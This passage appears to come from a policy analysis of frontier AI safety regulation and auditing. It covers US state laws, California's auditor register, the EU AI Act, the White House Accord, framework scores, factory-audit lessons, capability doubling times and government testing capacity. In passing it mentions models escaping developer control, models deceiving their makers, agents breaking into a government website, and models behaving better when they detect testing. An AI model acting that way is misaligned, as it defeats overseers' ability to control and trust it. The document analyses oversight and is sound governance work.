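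New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text closely follows California's law and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but developers have to report incidents within 72 hours and describe their practices in more detail. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office for the law inside its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising banks and insurers. As CSIS points out, legislators removed an earlier version's protection for whistleblowers, which would have been an easy way to learn what companies leave out of their reports.

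### How compulsory audits fell out of the bills

California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from independent experts, which came out in June 2025 and proposed outside evaluation of models. In July, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. The first version of New York's bill had a similar requirement, which was dropped after fierce opposition. Under the final laws, a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. A Massachusetts bill takes the same approach.

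Illinois's SB 315, which legislators had approved by June 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028 and puts obligations on the auditors as well as the developers. A Michigan bill contains a similar requirement but is at an earlier stage, and CSIS warns that the requirement may be dropped, as California's was.

The Illinois law matters beyond Illinois because frontier developers offer much the same models in every state, so an audit for one state can reveal a weakness that affects all of them. The delay before audits begin is long by industry standards. If major models keep appearing about every 110 days, roughly five will come out between mid-2026 and the start of 2028. Auditors could use the time to hire staff and develop methods, but Congress could override the law before the first audit.

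SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, and this "kill switch" requirement was one of the bill's most controversial parts. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement. The idea returned in California in September 2026 as a subject for study.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The legal news service Mondaq describes them as the first such framework in the United States.

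AB 1405 sets a minimum standard for AI audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not have a financial interest that could affect their judgement, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Each report must state what the auditor examined, what faults the company has to repair, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and what the audit could not establish. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer their cases to the attorney general.

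SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher grade of auditor. An auditor that proves its expertise in AI risk can become an Independent Verification Organisation (IVO), and must then report regularly on its methods and funding sources. Developers have a modest incentive to hire an IVO, because if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Lawyers do not yet know how much weight courts will give the audit. Another weakness, common to voluntary audits, is that careful companies are the most likely to want one.

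Still, the laws address the shortage of private verifiers, a practical obstacle to compulsory audits. That shortage led Americans for Responsible Innovation to propose starting with government examiners. California is trying to create a market for audits before developers are required to have them. By the time Illinois requires its first audits, developers may be able to choose from a list of firms that meet published rules on independence.

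Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The agency now has to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors during that year. The order also directed the agency to consult national experts and recommend stronger measures by 16 November 2026. These included the placement of IVO staff inside frontier developers, IVO verification of the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, a kill switch that the government could verify, and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. If California adopted the first two, it would move from optional audits towards the continuous supervision that Wills recommends, but with private staff instead of government officials.

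### The European Union's wider powers

European law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws. The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office can add a model below that threshold if it poses a similar risk. About fifteen models fell between the EU and California thresholds in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates. American state laws generally define a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts events such as serious disruption to infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

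The Act itself requires these developers, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, among others, have signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and it can expect more requests for information and access to its models.

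For most new frontier models, signatories must use independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. Kodama and Chen list what these evaluators should get, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards and a recommended minimum of 20 working days before release. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter if several developers want the same few experts in the same month.

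These evaluators find out what a model can do, but they do not have to judge whether the company as a whole has met the standard, so their work is not an audit in the strict sense. The European Commission makes that judgement, and it has had powers to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine does not rise with the size of the company.

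The Code also comes closer to the planning model than any other text with legal weight. A signatory must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to give its assumptions. It also has to outline the safeguards it would need at each level. If a company forecasts that it will have such a model in 18 months and will then need much stronger protection for its weights, the AI Office could ask whether it has begun to build that protection. But the Code does not require the company to give a start date, assign staff, or say what it will do if the work is late.

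### The federal government and the state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, and the Trump administration has put much of its effort into stopping states from passing their own laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents that order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

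An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts. The complaint that state laws are inconsistent is fairly weak for the frontier laws already signed. California and New York cover the same companies and require similar documents, and a developer that can meet New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents can also meet California's 15-day limit. The complaint would be stronger if several states required audits against different standards. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states' experiments. Congress can learn the most from Illinois's audit requirement, because no other state has tried one.

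A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring audits into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties would increase with the developer's size, measured partly by its spending on AI research and development. The bill's national standards would replace state rules, which mostly leave audits optional. Only one state audit requirement is compulsory, and it has not yet taken effect. A federal law that overrode state laws without requiring audits would eliminate it.

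The administration has become more interested in testing since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the software flaws the model could find. Officials considered requiring government review of such models before release, but the order the president signed in June set up a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements to examine unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

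The government also showed it could act against a model without an AI safety law. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such a step is fast and powerful, but it gives developers no standard to work towards, and they cannot prepare for a restriction without knowing in advance what will trigger it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company commits to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyber attacks, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring. An independent board committee will receive the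 findings and make sure the company fixes any faults.

The Accord has no legal force, though the president called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they should test. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had promised to. The text accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

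The original Accord had no deadlines, but officials announced some when they met the companies on 3 December. Each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor could criticise draft standards during that month, but could not give an opinion on the company's compliance until the standards were in place.

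News reports differ on one further promise, also due by 31 December. Reuters wrote, in its own words, that the companies would announce a "process" for putting technical controls in place. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes the White House sentence at length and gives the promise as "a roadmap and timeline". The parts of the sentence that Reuters quotes match Sputnik's version word for word. A direct quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase, even from an outlet that calls for some caution, so the companies most likely promised a set of dated steps.

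This makes the December statement the closest thing in American federal policy to the planning model. A timeline lets outsiders see when a company is late. But the promise concerns controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a problem companies already have. It sets no minimum period, so a four-month roadmap would satisfy it. No one in government has to read the roadmaps, compare them or ask what a company will do if it misses a date. Anthropic already publishes a list of dated safety goals, so it may have little to add.

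### Why the laws contain no multi-year plans

The laws that passed mostly require what leading developers were already doing. Companies had begun to publish safety frameworks before any law required it, so legislators could make the practice mandatory with little difficulty. Industry strongly opposed requirements that went further, such as the kill switch and the early audit clauses. CSIS describes the result as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

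The same people also worked on many of these texts. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, helped lead one of the EU Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on almost all the proposals. The governments therefore did not reach agreement independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence for frameworks than it looks.

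None of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison lists a multi-year plan among its main duties. Until recently no developer offered a model to copy, so legislators have not weighed such plans and rejected them. That began to change in 2026, with Anthropic's Roadmap and the timelines promised to the White House. If law keeps following company practice, dated plans could enter it the same way frameworks did. A legislator who wanted to speed this up could build on SB 53, which already makes a company's published promises binding, or on the EU Code, which already calls for forecasts. Adding dates and fallbacks would bring either document close to a safety plan.

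### Which public bodies help

Governments give developers some help, but mostly have no duty to. CAISI's tests can show a company a weakness before release, but only while the voluntary agreements last. In the EU, the AI Office has to support the drafting of codes of practice, which helps companies understand the law. The Act also requires national authorities to set up "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI systems with official guidance. These give priority to smaller firms and are of little use to a developer that needs to secure a data centre by 2028. SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which could support safety research at universities. None of these bodies has to do the forecasting, advising and coordinating that the planning model requires.

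On 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, Australian ministers announced that they would introduce a law for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to keep their models secure at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has not yet decided which companies the law would cover, when it would start or how large the penalties would be.

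The division of work resembles the one in Massachusetts, but the Australian Institute's announced role is to support the regulator and monitor international standards as they develop, not to advise companies confidentially.

In October, a parliamentary committee advised the government to expand "limited use protections", which restrict how far officials can use information a company volunteers against that company. The November announcement of the new law did not include them, but on the same day the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protections for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. If the final law includes them, a developer could tell officials about a failing safeguard with less fear of a fine. Ministers have not yet decided whether the developer could take the same problem to the Institute and get help fixing it.

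## Whether companies know how to plan for safety

The planning model assumes that companies are willing to make their systems safe but do not yet know how. Yet a law requiring multi-year plans would work only if companies knew enough to write good ones.

### What twelve companies have written down

The most detailed evidence comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the group SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One criterion asks whether a company states the most harm it is willing to risk in each area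 of risk, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it covers it partly and in little detail, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

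The median company scored 18%, which is less than the score for partly covering a criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
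|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column is more useful for telling inability from unwillingness. In governance, at least one company has already published a good policy for most measures, such as a board risk committee or a protected channel for staff who report problems, and other companies could copy it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance may exist because companies haven't adopted measures that are already available. In risk analysis, even the best answers are poor, and the researchers think suitable methods may not exist yet.

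The lowest scores are a mixture of the two. On safeguards against a model escaping its developer's control, the median score was 6% and the highest was 30%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to make a case that its models were safe but didn't explain how it would do so. Both companies wrote as if they didn't know the answer. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

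Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on having a process to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored 10% at most. Ignorance seems an unlikely explanation at OpenAI, because an early version of its framework included a team for this work and the current one does not. Seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on internal audit of AI risk. Those three are large publicly traded companies, so they almost certainly know how internal audit works.

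xAI's framework gives stronger grounds for suspecting a lack of will. Its draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks, and in August it published a final framework that left the thresholds out. xAI may have decided that they were badly chosen. It gave outsiders no way to tell.

### What a low score leaves open

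The researchers read documents and did not examine what companies do. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the words "appropriate governance function", and its score for internal challenge fell, but the councils may have kept meeting as before. A company may also write vaguely because its lawyers fear being held to precise promises, and California's fines for companies that break their own frameworks can only have increased that fear.

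Lack of knowledge may not be the only problem. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by a panel of experts, cites research showing that companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, which is a security task. Yet security is the part of AI safety that can borrow most from other fields, and the best framework in the SaferAI study scored 74% on it, against 40% for safeguards against misuse. If companies lacked only knowledge, their record on security should have been among the best. However, companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so outsiders may underrate their security.

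The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and several of them helped write the risk management model the criteria are based on. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose these ties and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Their scores for Anthropic predate its February 2026 policy, which includes dated goals and regular risk reports.

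With those cautions, the scores suggest that companies need both teaching and penalties, because the same company can be unwilling to appoint an internal auditor and unable to prove that its next model will stay under control. A regulator would do better to judge each safeguard separately and penalize companies only for ignoring one that a rival already uses successfully.

### Evidence from clothing factories

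No trial has compared AI companies that were audited with AI companies that got help. The closest research is on factories. *Virtue out of necessity* (Locke, Amengual and Mangla, 2009) studies a large American clothing company under the pseudonym ABC. After critics attacked its labour practices in the early 1990s, ABC adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers and hired a large staff to audit them. In 2006 only 24% of roughly 200 factories met the code, according to MIT News.

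The researchers used ABC's audit records and visited factories. Harvard Business School's *Virtue Out of Necessity*, a summary for managers, reports more than 300 interviews in Bangladesh, China, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and India. In three of those countries, the researchers found auditors who had begun to look for the causes of violations instead of only recording them.

- In the Dominican Republic, workers were breathing chemical fumes in an overheated building. ABC's staff suggested moving the equipment to the edge of the floor, and the ventilation improved.
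- A factory in Honduras ran too much overtime because ABC's rush orders disrupted its schedule. ABC persuaded the managers to rearrange the machines and shifts, at little cost, and the factory could then keep to the limits.
- In Bangalore, employees were working far beyond the legal limit of 60 hours a week, sometimes seven days in a row. An auditor worked out a smoother production process with the managers, which removed the need for the extra hours.

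Locke first thought that audits would work if they were better designed or better funded. He later came to believe that most managers "just need help", and that many had no real training in organising production.

This is good evidence that some violations come from a lack of know-how, but weaker evidence against audits with penalties, because ABC hardly used penalties. strategy+business' *Strategies for Improving Global Labor Practices*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that ABC rarely punished factories for failing or rewarded them for complying. Managers knew the company was unlikely to leave once it had placed an order, so the expected penalty was close to zero. The three factories are also examples, not a representative sample. The researchers found both approaches in many of the same factories, so the threat of an audit may have helped to persuade managers to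 cooperate. Locke told MIT News that "sometimes you do need a bit of a threat", especially where a solution is expensive.

A later study with a better design, *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2015), looked at Nike's suppliers. Nike had taught some of them lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that cuts waste and gives workers more responsibility. The study used records from more than 300 factories in eleven countries to compare changes at factories that adopted the method with changes at those that had not. Violations of labour standards, mainly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points, but health and safety did not improve.

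That second result should worry supporters of the planning model. In *Capability Building and Its Limitations*, Locke (2013) describes the theory behind such training, which is that a better-run factory earns more and can then afford to treat its workers well. The theory therefore relies on improvements that pay for themselves. Distelhorst and colleagues think the gains came from changed relations between managers and workers rather than from better management systems in general, which would explain why safety did not change. Locke had also changed his position by then. In *The World Is Not Scandinavia*, a reply to one of Locke's essays, Prakash (2013) credits him with recognizing the faults of both relying on audits and naively believing in building up suppliers' skills. The Journalist's Resource (2014) reports his view that governments had to play a larger part.

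The comparison with AI fails in several ways. ABC's suppliers were short of money and trained managers, while frontier developers employ some of the best-paid engineers in the world. The auditor in Bangalore could draw on production methods that had worked elsewhere for years, but a regulator visiting an AI company has no proven methods for dealing with a model that might deceive its makers. A manager can read a thermometer the day after moving a machine, whereas a company that improves its safeguards against a rare catastrophe may not learn for years whether they work. Holding back a model for four months is also expensive, while the three repairs were cheap.

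The lesson applies best to the more routine parts of AI safety, such as keeping records of what AI agents do or vetting staff who handle model weights. In these areas, one company's solution can help another, and an official familiar with both companies can pass it on.

### How far AI can move within one plan

Even a willing and capable company has to plan for systems that change very fast. METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute, 2026), a British study, used METR's stricter measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time, and estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four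 months.

If the length doubles every four months, it doubles three times between one annual audit and the next, and nine times during a three-year plan:

one year: 2³ = 8 times

three years: 2⁹ = 512 times

This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues, and such trends can slow down or speed up. But a rise of about that size has happened before. METR's figures run from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, which is more than 270 times as long. Anyone who wrote a three-year safety plan in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 could manage a few minutes of work, had to foresee a system that could work alone through two working days.

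METR says its present set of tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody knows how far beyond that the newest models have gone. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, models would make up a 20% shortfall in only about six weeks.

An error in the doubling time is far more serious because it compounds. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, before the correction, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The next table starts from 16 hours and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

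| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Length of task after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | About 5,000 times | 40 working years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | 4 working years |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times | Under 5 working months |

The fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of about five after one year and about a hundred after three. By then the top row's figure of 40 years means little, because no person has ever done a single task that long. A company that must predict in 2026 what its models will do in 2029 has to choose between these rows.

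Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. A model might give useful help with a biological weapon in ten minutes, while another might spend a month on harmless bookkeeping. Still, longer tasks mean an AI agent does more between human checks, so the trend toward longer tasks is directly relevant to the risk of sabotage.

Fast progress in AI undermines both approaches to regulation. In a multi-year plan, the safeguards for the third year may be wrong because the company expected to have a different system by then. An audit's findings go out of date, and so do its tests. METR built its tasks to measure the best models, and within a few years the tasks were too easy for the best models. An auditor who used the same tasks every year would eventually see every company get full marks and be unable to tell which was the most dangerous.

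### Planning without a reliable forecast

Supporters of planning can reply that nobody has to commit to a single forecast. They have three remedies, which work unevenly.

One option is to revise the plan as evidence comes in, as in the annual planning cycle. An eightfold change can happen between yearly revisions, but less than a doubling between quarterly ones. Frequent revision keeps a plan accurate but makes it easier to abandon. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts attack its safeguards. Google DeepMind had a measurable threshold, a doubling of the speed of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and replaced it with the word "substantially". Neither company explained its changes. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length when it removed its pledge to pause.

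A fixed plan is easier to check than a flexible one, because anyone can compare it with what the company did. A plan can combine both strengths if the company may change only some parts of it. The company could fix the amount of risk it considers acceptable and its commitments for the next six or twelve months, but leave later commitments open to revision. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated limit on risk makes any weakening visible. The company could then replace one safeguard with another when it learned something, but would have to say publicly if it decided to accept more risk.

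Another remedy is to prepare for several scenarios. This works better than the last table suggests if the company forecasts when a model will reach a given level, rather than what level a model will reach by a given year. For example, the trigger in the invented three-year plan was a model that can complete half of a set of month-long research projects. Starting from METR's estimate of 16 hours, AI would reach that level in about 10 months on the fastest trend, 13 or 14 months on the middle one and 22 months on the slowest. A company can plan for a range this wide. If 16 hours was an underestimate, AI would reach that level sooner on all three trends.

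In the same invented plan, the developer needed 21 months to build and test an isolated data centre. If it began at the 16-hour mark, it would finish just in time on the slowest trend and seven or eight months late on the middle one. The company cannot tell from the scenarios which one is right, but waiting for more evidence is unsafe in all of them.

Planners' main remedy is the trigger, which replaces a date with a test result. Companies already use triggers. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), an online comparison of three companies' policies, reports that Anthropic's policy at the time called for a full assessment when a model was four times more capable on relevant tests, measured in computing power, or after six months of other improvements. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below the level it considered dangerous.

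A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. The level at which it has to be set follows from how long the safeguard takes:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the dangerous level is a month-long project, or about 167 working hours, and the doubling time is four months. If the safeguard is a rule that staff approve every change an AI agent makes, and the company can introduce it within a month, the trigger can be set at 140 hours. The data centre takes 21 months, so its trigger has to be set at about four and a half hours. METR has already measured a leading model at 16 hours, so a company that adopted this trigger today would find it had already been reached.

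Triggers work well for measures that a company can switch on quickly, such as limits on access, human approval or a pause, but badly for slower ones that need new buildings or research. They also require deciding in advance what happens when a trigger is met, and the 2025 policies gave little detail on this. Anthropic had described the capabilities that would require its next level of protection, but had not yet defined that protection. It also made only informal forecasts of whether a model would cross a threshold before the next round of tests.

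### Auditing without a fixed date

Auditors could also respond by checking more often than once a year. Brundage and colleagues would add a review at each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between. With a major model released about every 110 days and a four-month doubling time, the length of tasks a model can do would grow by a factor of 1.9 between release reviews, compared with eight between annual audits.

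Reviewing each major model at release prevents stale results for anything that a machine can record or an auditor can check in a few weeks, but it helps less with judgements that take longer. A moderately thorough audit lasts several months, so an auditor who started afresh with each model would often deliver an opinion on one that the company had already replaced. The review at each release would therefore have to be narrow and rely on a slower examination of how the company makes decisions. Companies would also have some control over the timing of reviews, since they decide which models to call major, unless the law based the trigger on a test result or the computing power used.

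Auditing more often cannot fix a test that has become too easy. Someone has to write a harder one, which takes more work as models improve. To learn how long a task takes a skilled person, testers have to pay people to do it. For a set of 50 tasks that each take about a month, with three people attempting every task, the timing alone would take 150 months of expert work, or twelve and a half years' pay. Several companies or a public body could share that cost, but they would need to start well before the old tests failed. Frequent audits can therefore keep up with fast progress only if someone has planned ahead.

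### Preparations that cannot wait for a forecast

A company can postpone much of its safety planning without harm. It can write a filter for a new kind of dangerous request in weeks, and appoint a risk officer or set up a board committee within a few months. A forecast for 2029 adds little to this work. But a few kinds of preparation take so long that the company has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

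Physical security is the clearest case, as Anthropic's doubts about whether it can isolate its networks in time suggest. Unlike some other precautions, strong security is useful even if progress slows, because thieves already have a reason to steal models. Building it too early loses a company some money and convenience, but a company that builds it too late can't recover the lost time, although it can stop training larger models until the work is done.

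Hiring skilled staff also takes time. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At that rate, a company of 5,000 people would need 250 to 500 specialists, and would have to find them, vet them and teach them about its own systems while competing with rivals for them. A regulator could reasonably ask how many the company has now and how many it expects to hire this year, since neither answer depends on a view about the future of AI.

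Research has the longest and least predictable lead time. More money will usually finish a building sooner, but it may not produce a way to tell whether a model is deceiving its makers. A June 2028 deadline for that discovery would be a guess, but a plan can commit the company to things within its control, such as the number of researchers, their share of its computing power, and how it will limit its models if they find nothing. The loss-of-control scores suggest that the industry knows least about this area. Several companies may also soon need the same answer, which makes this research the strongest candidate for shared, publicly funded work.

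## Whether outsiders can find out what they need to know

The companies hold most of the information a regulator needs. An auditor may lack the skill or access to find a problem, or may not want to upset a paying client. A company that writes its own safety plan can leave out its worst problems.

### Public and private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine industries to work out who should examine AI developers. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and kept those that, like AI, change fast, judging by how many patents firms file. They then picked a typical product or security system from each. Eight of the cases are American: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, financial securities, company accounts, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth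 is the European Union's audits of large online platforms.

Stein and colleagues recorded whether officials or private firms did each of three tasks in an audit: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Officials did more of the work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where experts were unsure of the risks, where a company's claims were expensive to verify, and where the audit exposed sensitive information. The researchers call this combination criticality. In aviation, where criticality is high, officials take part in all three tasks. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

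From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for assigning any AI audit.

1. **Decide how critical the audit is.** If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. A company should choose its own auditor only if experts understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** If there are many audits to do and they involve few secrets, private firms with the right staff may do them more cheaply.
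3. **Match the auditor to the answers.** A critical audit needs independence most, and a routine one needs capacity.

By this logic, officials would run the AI tests that require looking inside a model or handling dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Private firms, under public oversight, could examine governance and most security, and run tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers.

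The study shows who audits in each industry, but not whether the audits work. Even if officials do a poor job of certifying aircraft, following the three steps would still lead to copying them. Its findings on access are more directly useful. Officials in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity can demand information at any time, while those overseeing accounting and power grids can generally do so only if they suspect something. An AI regulator with the weaker power could not demand information from a company that hid its problems well enough to avoid suspicion.

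Stein and colleagues also estimated how many staff a public body would need. They counted about 40 American officials working on nuclear cybersecurity, 1,200 on medical devices and 1,800 on aviation, then scaled these numbers to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250 to 2,000 people, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from aviation 600 to 900. They concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff.

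Scaling 40 officials up to as many as 2,000 is a very rough method, and Stein and colleagues admit that an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. A developer that doubles its sales, for example, does not need twice as many inspectors. Their assumption that examining one model for one threat could take up to a dozen people is more helpful.

### What government testers can afford

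In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI, the American government's testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release. If it ran out of time, for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in its critique that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. It would be weakest when several developers released models at once.

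Suppose CAISI had to test each model for four dangers, with a dozen people on each danger. Testing one model would take 48 people, and testing three in the same month would take 144. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and CAISI's budget at about $15 million. Even if CAISI spent nothing on computing, its budget would pay for about 43 people, fewer than it would need to test one model.

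CAISI's budget consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million to do all of them. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill would authorise $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before release. Transformer calculates that it has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this comparison is only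 suggestive.

CAISI also lacks protection from politics. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days after he started, and his successor resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, which keeps researchers and customers from using them. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports of that order. No company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

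Too little money can make a test misleading as well as late. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is in cyber attacks, because a model can do more with more computing power (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, so even an expensive test can make it look safer than it is.

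Under OpenAI's rule, a developer gets automatic permission when CAISI misses a deadline, so a developer in a hurry benefits from a weak CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests replacing the automatic permission with a limited extension. The developer would then wait longer when the government is slow, but it would also have a reason to lobby for a better-funded CAISI.

The critique also questions whether the United States needs a private market of auditors. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves. With about five frontier developers, officials could do the work, perhaps sooner than a new profession could establish itself, and the companies would not be paying them. Using officials fits the second of Stein and colleagues' steps better than their own preference for private governance audits does. The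 government would still have to compete for experts with the companies it examines. Many recruits would come from those companies, and the OpenAI proposal has no rules on conflicts of interest or on how soon recruits could go back.

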